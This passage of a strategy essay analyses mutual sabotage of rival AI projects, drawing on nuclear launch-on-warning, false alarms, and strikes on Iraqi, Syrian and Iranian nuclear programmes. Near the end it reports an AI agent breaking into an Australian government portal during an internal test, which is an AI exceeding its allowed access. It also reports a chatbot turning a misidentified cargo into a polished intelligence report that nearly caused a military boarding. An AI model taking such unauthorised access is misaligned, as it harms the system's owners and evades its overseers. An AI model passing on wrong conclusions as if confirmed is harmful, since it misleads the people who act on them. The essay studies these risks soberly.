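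Even the vocabulary is unsettled. The American summary of the results of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September used "super intelligence" where the usual term had been "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American choice of term (People's Daily, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Since the phrase apparently replaced the ordinary name for the technology, it is poor evidence that either government was discussing machines far beyond human ability.

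Public statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, since a Chinese government that was secretly racing, or preparing to sabotage American laboratories, would also have reason to condemn rivalry. Rendall and colleagues also look at China's behaviour and see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

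If that reading is right, the usual scenario in which a frightened China attacks an American project describes a possible future better than the present. A government that does not expect superintelligence to decide who rules has little reason to go to war over it. The belief that the winner takes everything is more common in Washington, and the leading companies are so far American. A leading country that holds this belief may want to attack to stay ahead.

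Private opinion among American security officials seems less settled than the slogans suggest. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures for their OpenAI paper, published in February 2026, and none was confident that they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought the effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed the technology. Another expert said officials had "a visceral belief gap" rather than an information gap.

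Such disbelief lowers the risk of a preventive attack for now, but it is a poor long-term safeguard. An official who has read the forecasts without quite believing them could change their mind within days of seeing a rival's AI track a missile submarine or break into a military network. By then the rival would already be well ahead, and there might be little time left to attack.

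## How does this differ from launching nuclear weapons on warning?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear a "hair-trigger balance," a nuclear image that usually refers to launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. A government in that position, like one that believes it is losing its chance to sabotage a rival, may act on evidence it has had no time to check because it expects to be unable to act later. But a president facing a missile warning has minutes to decide, and radar can detect the threat. A government worried about a rival's AI project has more time but can observe much less.

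### Half an hour from launch to impact

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, describes how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of the rising missile |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real |
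| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the available advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
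| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin firing |

The president has about seven minutes to think, and some of that time passes before radar has confirmed the warning. Blair puts the upper limit at ten minutes (The Japan Times, 2017). He notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Only the president can order a launch, so General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, described his own job as giving advice (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nobody can countermand the order if the alarm later proves false.

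The main technical safeguard is that the satellites detect heat while the radars bounce radio waves off solid objects, so a fault that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. The Nautilus Institute describes how Strategic Command uses this "dual phenomenology" to judge whether a reported launch is a threat.

The deadline exists because American land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions Russia knows, and a large attack could destroy many of them before they launched. War on the Rocks traces the American posture to the 1970s, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet missiles could wipe out the Minuteman force and its command centers. In 1979 the United States adopted a policy of "launch under attack", which required the Minutemen to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, published by the National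 Security Archive (2019), had already favored firing on warning as "the best military answer" to one kind of Soviet strike on the silos. A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes, but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

Launching on warning is the clearest case of a closing window. The chance that a president can still use a silo missile may fall from near certainty to almost nothing in half an hour, and everyone involved knows the timing.

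### False alarms and what ended them

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning center, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. After six minutes, satellites had not confirmed any missiles and the leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

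NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Most accounts blame a technician who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

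In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip apparently caused two more alarms. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages giving the number of missile launches as 000, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders established that the sensors had detected nothing unusual. During one of these alarms, an aide called the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling President Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, place the episode in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

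On 26 September 1983, new Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Minutes later, ground radars still showed nothing. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket plumes. Relations were unusually bad that year, and a secret 1990 American review concluded that Washington may inadvertently have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" (described in The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015).

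On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights and thought it might be an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it would not land in Russia.

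Human judgement mattered in all these cases, most of all in Petrov's, but the people involved could also rely on physical evidence. A real attack would have shown up on a second kind of sensor, followed a course towards its targets and ended in explosions, so anyone who waited a few minutes would have learned whether the attack was real.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that more false alerts were likely but that "human safeguards" would stop anyone from doing something irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. He argues that officials might have been jumpier and gone further if the same faults had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet officers might notice an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. A defense official replied only that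 he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Schelling's model of two sides with imperfect warning systems describes the same danger.

### More time, weaker evidence

The table compares a president deciding whether to launch on warning with a government deciding whether to maim a rival's AI project.

| | Launch on warning | Maiming attack |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | An attack that seems to be under way | A capability that a rival seems to be building |
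| Time to decide | Minutes | Probably days to months |
| What is lost by waiting | Land-based missiles, and perhaps the national leadership | The chance to stop the project, and perhaps the balance of power |
| Cost of acting in error | Nuclear war | Anything from an unnoticed hack to a war between nuclear powers |
| Can the act be graded or repeated? | Barely, since nobody can recall a missile | Yes, from slowing a training run to bombing a datacenter |
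| When a false alarm becomes plain | Within about half an hour | Perhaps never |
| What removes the pressure | A second strike | Nothing as dependable |

A government with two months can use the extra time to get a second opinion, question its rival's diplomats or wait for a spy's next report. It can also begin with a mild measure and see what happens. In this respect, the term "hair-trigger" exaggerates the danger, at least while AI progress takes months.

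But time helps only if the government can use it to learn something. In a hypothetical case, officers think a missile warning has a 10 percent chance of being real. Their radars would detect 99 percent of real attacks and show nothing in 99 percent of false alarms. If the radars show nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.1 percent.

An intelligence agency investigating an AI project has no such instrument. In the earlier example about false alarms, the agency's warning signs left a 32 percent chance that a project was a bid for dominance. Suppose the agency then consults a source inside the project who would report proof of a real bid half the time and mistake a harmless project for a bid a tenth of the time. If the source reports nothing, the chance of a real bid falls only to 21 percent, because the source would miss half of real bids. In the closing-window model, that is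 still enough to justify deniable hacking if the window is closing fast. The agency would need about eleven such sources, working independently and all reporting nothing, to become as sure as the officers were after checking the radar once.

A missile alarm also resolves quickly. If no warheads have landed after half an hour, officials know it was false. A suspicion about an AI project has no equivalent deadline. If the rival has not built superintelligence by the end of the year, it may be taking longer than expected, and officials can go on believing in the threat. Even an attack may not settle the question. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the occupiers could search the country for weapons of mass destruction and find none, but a government that secretly ruins a training run will probably never learn what the finished model could have done. It may conclude that it averted a disaster and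 act sooner next time.

Having milder options has a similar drawback. A president who doubts a missile warning has a powerful reason not to act on it, because a mistaken launch would kill millions of people. A government that can slow a training run without leaving evidence has much less reason to be sure before acting. It may make small mistakes repeatedly, while its rival keeps track of them.

### What would allow a government to wait?

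Missile submarines remove most of the pressure on a president to decide within half an hour. In Blair's timeline, the submarines begin firing after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and each launches a missile every 15 seconds. A president who doubts an alarm can therefore wait to see whether it is real, risking the land-based missiles but not the ability to retaliate.

This is one reason some strategists want to scrap the land-based missiles altogether, a proposal The Japan Times reported. The United States has kept them, along with the option to launch them promptly, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a consistent policy since the Cold War.

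Submarines still need an order to fire. In a study of how to give presidents more time, the Institute for Defense Analyses considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system, in the 1980s to deal with this problem. If nuclear weapons were exploding and nobody could reach the country's leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile silos. Perimeter was alarming, but it gave Soviet leaders one less reason to fire early because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

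A government watching a rival's AI project has no obvious source of similar reassurance. A second-strike force is reassuring because it can still retaliate after the enemy's worst attack, but a government that fears decisive capability fears that its rival could disable that force. If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not do this, the submarines already offer protection, at least against conquest, and governments can wait. If he is wrong, or if leaders think he is, the submarines offer little reassurance.

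The closing-window model suggests that exposed datacenters could play the role submarines play in nuclear deterrence. A government has no reason to hurry if a late attack will work as well as an early one, and MAIM's proposal that states leave their datacenters exposed could assure each side that it can still intervene later. However, a country controls the submarines it relies on, whereas a frightened government would have to trust its rival to keep the rival's datacenters exposed. Exposure also stops being useful once the rival's AI can block an attack by itself.

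Mazarr looks for the equivalent of a second strike in the resilience of the state that might be attacked. He wants that state to keep the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. This would help a government that feared for its own AI projects, but it would do less for one that feared what a rival's project might become. For that problem, Mazarr relies on each side keeping up with the other in AI.

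### Retaliation or preemption?

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction by requiring governments to be willing to attack first, against a rival that has not attacked anyone. Mutual assured destruction requires them to be able to retaliate, and if it works they never do. Mazarr credits the Cold War peace to leaders who saw that a nuclear first strike would be futile, but a maiming attack might not look futile.

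Wildeford and Delaney compare the two systems in more detail. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work:

1. A nuclear attack is a clear red line.
2. The victim can see the attack coming.
3. The victim knows who launched it.
4. The victim's ability to retaliate survives.
5. The retaliation gets through.
6. Nuclear weapons do not readily escape their owners' control.
7. Both sides understand all of this.

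They judge that MAIM lacks the first three and the last, and that the other three are in doubt. They worry that attacks would be hard to attribute, partly because an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and partly because an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents might have no identifiable operator. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible, because the victim could threaten to retaliate. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

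Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies the standards of retaliatory deterrence to sabotage deterrence, which needs neither a second strike nor attribution because it does not rely on retaliation. A developer who expects the project to fail has a reason to hold back, regardless of who makes it fail. They also point out that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though its own assumptions have come under strain.

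Hendrycks and Khoja's explanation answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's points. A state can sabotage a datacenter without forces that could survive a first strike, and the prospect of anonymous sabotage might deter a racing government. But the explanation concedes Mazarr's objection that MAIM depends on first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja can still fairly deny that this is as dangerous as he thinks, because a maiming attack does not disarm its victim, as a strike on the crowded airfields of the early 1950s would have. Relying on first strikes is therefore less dangerous for MAIM than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests, provided that the attack stays limited to the AI project.

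The reply is weaker on retaliation by the victim. Even if a saboteur may not need a second strike, the country it sabotages may be capable of one, and has many less drastic ways to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both do. Wildeford and Delaney's point that a victim's threats could deter sabotage therefore still holds, whatever one calls the sabotage.

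Attribution also matters more than the reply implies. Suppose that Russia ruins an American training run with code that resembles China's, hoping to slow one rival and have the other take the blame. The United States might then retaliate against China, which had done nothing. Cold War strategists called a war provoked by a third party a "catalytic" war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves name Russia as a country that has a weak AI programme and might become desperate. MAIM may deter without attribution, but attribution would make a crisis more stable.

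### When the AI case would come to resemble the nuclear one

A government's main advantage over a president with a missile warning is time, and a fast enough intelligence recursion would remove it. A recursion that takes days to weeks, as Abecassis fears, rather than months to years would also limit the kinds of attack available. Covert sabotage is slow, because saboteurs have to gain access and then do damage gradually enough for it to look like bad luck. If a recursion takes ten days and an agency needs a week to convince its leaders that it has begun, three days remain, which is too short for a campaign of small faults in the rival's training runs to work. Unless the saboteurs had prepared a faster attack in advance, the leaders would have no intermediate option between missiles and doing nothing.

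A government that foresaw this problem might prepare its sabotage in advance and let software trigger it. It could, for example, hide code in a rival's datacenter that would corrupt any training run above a certain size. Even Perimeter had people in the bunker, and its trigger was nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The hidden code would have to respond to signs of an intelligence recursion, none of which are as clear. A large commercial training run might set it off. If both governments had planted such code, the first failure could lead the victim to activate its own, and the exchange might be over before either leader had heard about it.

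Keeping people in the decision chain does not guarantee good decisions. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. But people have a chance to notice that something is odd, as Petrov did.

AI could also shorten a decision by producing the intelligence behind it. A recent American case shows how, although it did not concern AI sabotage or any country's AI projects. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept it.

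*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result as a standard report, whose familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. According to the passages of CNN's account in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, then called it off.

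CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded. Boarding a merchant ship is a hostile act, but governments have settled worse incidents without fighting. How the error spread is more informative than this guess. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model was under direct human supervision. The supervising analyst missed the mistake, and the officials who caught it had very little time left.

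The episode resembles the alarms of June 1980, when false numbers arrived in the usual format of a NORAD message. But NORAD's officers could compare those numbers with satellite and radar data. In the report on the ship, one chatbot had combined two kinds of intelligence, and neither provided an independent check on its conclusion, though seeing both might have reassured a reader. Schuler adds that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information from AI.

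Analysts may also become worse at checking. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". It would be a particular risk with intelligence about a rival's AI, because so few officials could judge the technical evidence themselves. In the Middle East, a boarding party could at least have opened the ship's containers, but officials who read an equally polished report that a Chinese datacenter had begun an intelligence recursion would have no comparable way to check it.

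## Does sabotage stop a programme, and does it stay limited?

A government that is sure its rival has crossed a red line still has to ask what an attack would achieve and what would follow. The closing-window model represents these with *s*₀, the chance that an attack works, and *C*, its cost. The earlier examples assumed values for both. There is no public record of one state sabotaging another's frontier AI project, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which governments have attacked for much the same reason, to stop a rival from becoming too strong later.

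### Attacks on nuclear programmes before 2025

The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, but never did so. In 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued the next year that bombing would at best delay the programme by a few years and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather see a Chinese test than make an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

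William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs these debates and also describes how poorly American analysts understood the programme. The analysts expected the first bomb to contain plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it contained enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. An attack on Baotou alone would therefore have left the bomb's fuel supply intact.

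Israel knew its target much better when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. The reactor, which French engineers were building near Baghdad, had not started running, and it was unclear what Iraq meant to do with it. The raid wrecked the reactor, Iraq never rebuilt it, and the fighting did not spread, partly because Iraq was already at war with Iran. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a secret, dedicated weapons programme based on enriching uranium. Inspectors learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

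Israel's 2007 raid on a reactor in eastern Syria went better for the attacker. Syria had apparently relied on North Korean help and did not rebuild. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny that the reactor had existed and avoid having to retaliate.

Stuxnet is the main precedent for covert sabotage. Most accounts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the engineers had reason to blame bad parts. Abecassis writes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to about two years, and Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010, when researchers discovered the worm, than in 2009. Stuxnet also spread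 beyond Natanz and infected tens of thousands of computers. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco. It is uncertain how far these attacks were revenge for Stuxnet, but the sabotage did not lead to war.

These cases don't give a general success rate, because governments choose whom to attack. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected the instances from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider it if the two had fought before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state's expectations about a particular rival matter as much as the technology. However, Fuhrmann and Kreps looked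 only at targets without nuclear weapons, and the leading AI powers have them.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran has since become the longest test of whether repeated attacks can stop a programme. Israel started bombing on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States joined in and hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The attackers knew a lot beforehand because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had visited Iran's declared sites for years. But on 12 June Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

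President Trump said that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that early intelligence assessments suggested a setback of months. According to later American estimates reported by Middle East Eye (2026), Iran would have needed about three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and about nine months to a year afterwards. By May 2026, the United States and Israel had fought a much larger war against Iran for two months, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. Three sources told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the estimate of nine months to a year had not changed.

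These figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. On that basis, the June 2025 strikes look more effective than a delay of a few months suggests, because almost a year later Iran had apparently not recovered the lost time. The 2026 bombing looks less effective, since two months of it did not increase the time Iran would need.

Much of the explanation is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Kimball cites a CNN account of a classified briefing in which General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said the United States had targeted the tunnel entrances at Isfahan because the storage areas were too deep for even its largest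 bunker-busting bomb. Kimball thinks centrifuges probably survived too.

Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judge the bombing more favourably. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes their assessment that the strikes badly set back Iran's ability to make a weapon by wrecking facilities and killing key personnel. That could be true even though the uranium survived, but it would mean that building the device was Iran's hardest remaining step. The American agencies have not changed their estimate, which suggests that they consider the damage to this step less serious.

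In 2025 the fighting stayed fairly limited. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days of the American strikes. But on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck American allies around the Gulf and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis, and the conflict was still going on in December. The war shows that an attacker has a reason to strike again if the first attack fails to end the programme. It is not a clear example of sabotage escalating, though, because Washington had several aims, including regime change.

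Iran's leaders may also want a bomb more than they did before the war. In *The Iran War*, Bunn expects the fighting to leave a weakened, embittered regime that is more determined to build one. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that American agencies believe the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is keener on a nuclear weapon than his father was.

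Outsiders also know less about the programme than they did before the first bombing. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and in November 2026 the IAEA told member states that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran said that talks about monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* warns that other states with nuclear ambitions may conclude that they should hide their work.

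This matters for MAIM because its defenders expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Iran's history partly supports them, since it accepted extensive monitoring in 2015 after years of sanctions, sabotage and Israeli threats. But a threat can secure access only if the target expects that granting access will keep it safe, and the June 2025 strikes hit plants that inspectors had been visiting. In the closing-window model, an attacker whose strike ended its view of the programme must base its next estimate of *p* on worse evidence, and its rival is now more hostile.

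### When the target has nuclear weapons

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so an attack on either country's AI projects would be much riskier, with little historical precedent to judge it by.

No state has bombed the nuclear programme of a great power that already had the bomb. The Soviet Union apparently considered it in 1969, after border clashes with China. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union never carried one out. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to hit Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That is some evidence that a conventional attack on a nuclear power's important strategic equipment can stay below nuclear retaliation. But the two countries had already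 been fighting a full-scale war for more than three years, so the case does not show whether such an attack would start a war in peacetime.

The one suggestive case of covert sabotage is the reported US campaign against North Korea's missile programme. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the programme, some years after the country's first nuclear test. Many North Korean missiles failed, but later in 2017 others showed enough range to reach the United States. North Korea did not go to war over the reported sabotage, but any delay to its programme was short.

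The record therefore offers some evidence that covert sabotage of a nuclear power can stay limited, but almost none that missile strikes on its datacenters would. Even a small risk of escalation can change whether sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose that a hack itself costs the attacker 5, as in the earlier example of deniable hacking, and that a war between nuclear powers would cost 1,000. A 1.5 percent chance that the hack leads to war adds 15 to its expected cost, bringing *C* to 20. When the window is closing only slightly, that doubles the threshold for *p*, from 33 percent to 67 percent. The decision may therefore depend on whether the chance of escalation is 1.5 percent or a tenth of that, which an intelligence agency could not honestly claim to know.

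### Are AI projects easier to stop?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that an AI project is hard to protect. Building a frontier datacenter deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could interfere during construction, and expanding the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers would remain a danger at any depth.

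They also argue that a developer has to worry about every rival, since any one of them could disable the project. If three rivals each had an independent 40 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 78 percent of the time. This is a good argument for deterrence, but having more rivals also raises the risk of a mistaken attack on a developer that is holding back. If each of the three had an independent 10 percent chance of attacking a harmless project in error, its developer would face a 27 percent chance of attack.

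Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering early, and they can go back to the last good saved version. A Stuxnet-style worm would have to work across different types of hardware and different operators, and a developer who spotted it could cut the power before it spread far. Missiles and drones would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware, and an attacker may not be willing to use them openly.

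The delay an attack causes depends heavily on the share of chips it destroys. Suppose a training run would take 100 days on all of a developer's chips, the work is spread evenly across them, and nobody replaces losses. Destroying 11 percent of the chips, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet hit, would lengthen the run to 112 days. Destroying half would lengthen it to 200 days. The attacker would have to destroy 90 percent to lengthen it to 1,000 days.

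Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants. Interrupting one enormous training run may require hitting only a few sites, perhaps one. Preventing the rival from starting again elsewhere would require treating much of its computing industry as a target, because a determined government could take over datacenters that had been serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors are mostly describing the interruption of a run when they call sabotage easy, while Mazarr is mostly describing the prevention of a restart when he calls it impossible.

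If a chip shortage kept the victim from replacing its losses for a year or two, a few strikes would do lasting harm. The supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress. But an attacker who damaged it might also hurt third countries and its own AI industry, and the victim would keep every chip that survived.

Iran's most valuable asset was a stock of uranium that it could keep in tunnels. A finished AI model is a set of files, which is far easier to copy and hide, so a strike on the datacenter that trained it may come too late to destroy it. However, an intelligence recursion would need huge numbers of chips for as long as it ran, whereas a few bombs' worth of uranium is dangerous without a large industry behind it. Destroying the chips would therefore limit how much research the model could do, even though it would not delete the model.

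### Can delay be enough?

Whether sabotage can stop a project depends on how often the attacker can repeat it. If each successful attack sets the developer back three months and the saboteurs need six months to prepare the next, the developer makes three months' progress in every six, and a two-year project takes about four years. To stop the project altogether, each attack must undo all the work done since the last one. Developers also learn from attacks, and if each one sets them back only half as much as the one before, the delays are three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, and never add up to more than six months.

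Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced MAIM, expect a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", which is a more modest claim than the name implies. Part of their disagreement with Abecassis is therefore about how much a postponement is worth.

Sabotage could help a close rival a great deal. In the earlier example, the United States entered an intelligence recursion six months before China and turned that lead into five years of progress at the old pace. If sabotage delayed the American project by six months before the recursion began, both countries would enter it together and neither would have the decisive lead. Russia would gain much less from the same attack, because its AI programme is too weak for six months to bring it near the front.

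Saboteurs cannot choose the length of the delay so precisely. If the attack set the Americans back nine months instead of six, China would be three months ahead. The United States would then have the same preventive motive that China had before, along with a recent attack to retaliate for. If the attack delayed the Americans by only, say, two months, China would still be behind and its rival would be on guard. Neither government would know for some time whether the attack had removed the American lead or put China ahead.

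Abecassis is more concerned about what happens when a threat of delay fails to deter. He writes that states will accept great risks for superintelligence if they think it offers lasting security or dominance, and that the prospect of a short delay is unlikely to stop them. The threatening state would then have to threaten worse harm, such as attacks on power grids or other assets unrelated to AI. That would turn a strategy of denial into one of punishment. Strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment, because it does not depend on a willingness to cause pain for its own sake. An attacker whose small acts of sabotage failed might therefore escalate even if the victim had not retaliated.

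His argument has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. Leaders are often averse to risk, and a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter a cautious government even if the expected return were favourable. The companies that pay for most frontier AI have shareholders and lenders who may be even more cautious. An investor might refuse to fund a datacenter that foreign saboteurs will probably disable for a year, even without believing that they will destroy it.

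Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that attacks which only delay a determined racer still harm it and show the attacker's resolve. They are probably right about the harm, at least in the short run. Iran's programme brought it years of sabotage, the deaths of scientists, and finally a war, and by late 2026 there was still no public sign that it had built a bomb. But sanctions, diplomacy and Iran's own reluctance may explain as much of that restraint as sabotage does. The money a target spends on protection also makes it harder to attack. Iran put its Fordow plant inside a mountain, and Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. American laboratories already have good reasons to improve their security, since thieves want their models, and a first round of foreign sabotage might simply persuade them to do it sooner. That would make the next attack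 harder and leave the attacker less time to act.

The claim about resolve is less persuasive. A mild attack shows that the attacker will take a small risk. The victim may infer that a bigger attack is coming, or that the attacker chose a small one because it was afraid of a bigger fight. Iran endured many smaller attacks before June 2025 without giving up enrichment. The victim also can't infer from a successful attack at one level what the attacker will do at the next, where the chance of war is much higher.

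### Sabotage or accident?

Sabotage also can't send a message unless the victim recognises it as sabotage. Training a large model involves enough randomness that results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. The cause of the North Korean missile failures was similarly unclear. Some outside experts credited American hackers, others blamed poor manufacturing, and the North Koreans may not have known the cause either.

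The ambiguity also makes it easier to mistake a real accident for sabotage, especially once a crisis has begun. Suppose a training run fails in a way that is five times as likely under sabotage as under an ordinary fault. In calm times, investigators might start by assuming that 1 percent of failed runs were sabotaged. The way this run failed raises their estimate to about 5 percent, and they keep looking for a bug. During a confrontation, they might start at 30 percent, so the same failure raises their estimate to 68 percent, and officials may start discussing retaliation.

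Secret sabotage can directly undermine crisis stability because a government that refrains from attacking can still be blamed for its rival's accidental setbacks. If it expects to be blamed anyway, it gains less by refraining.

The Syrian case suggests that hiding responsibility can also keep the peace, since Israel's silence gave Assad a way to avoid retaliating. An AI company might likewise be glad to announce a technical delay, and its government glad not to challenge that explanation. This works if the victim privately knows who was responsible and why but can publicly pretend not to, and it works badly if the victim has to guess.

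### Intrusions nobody ordered

Investigators who find a sophisticated intruder in a government network can be less sure than they were before 2026 that a person decided to break in. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a portal run by the government agency Services Australia during an internal OpenAI test. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).

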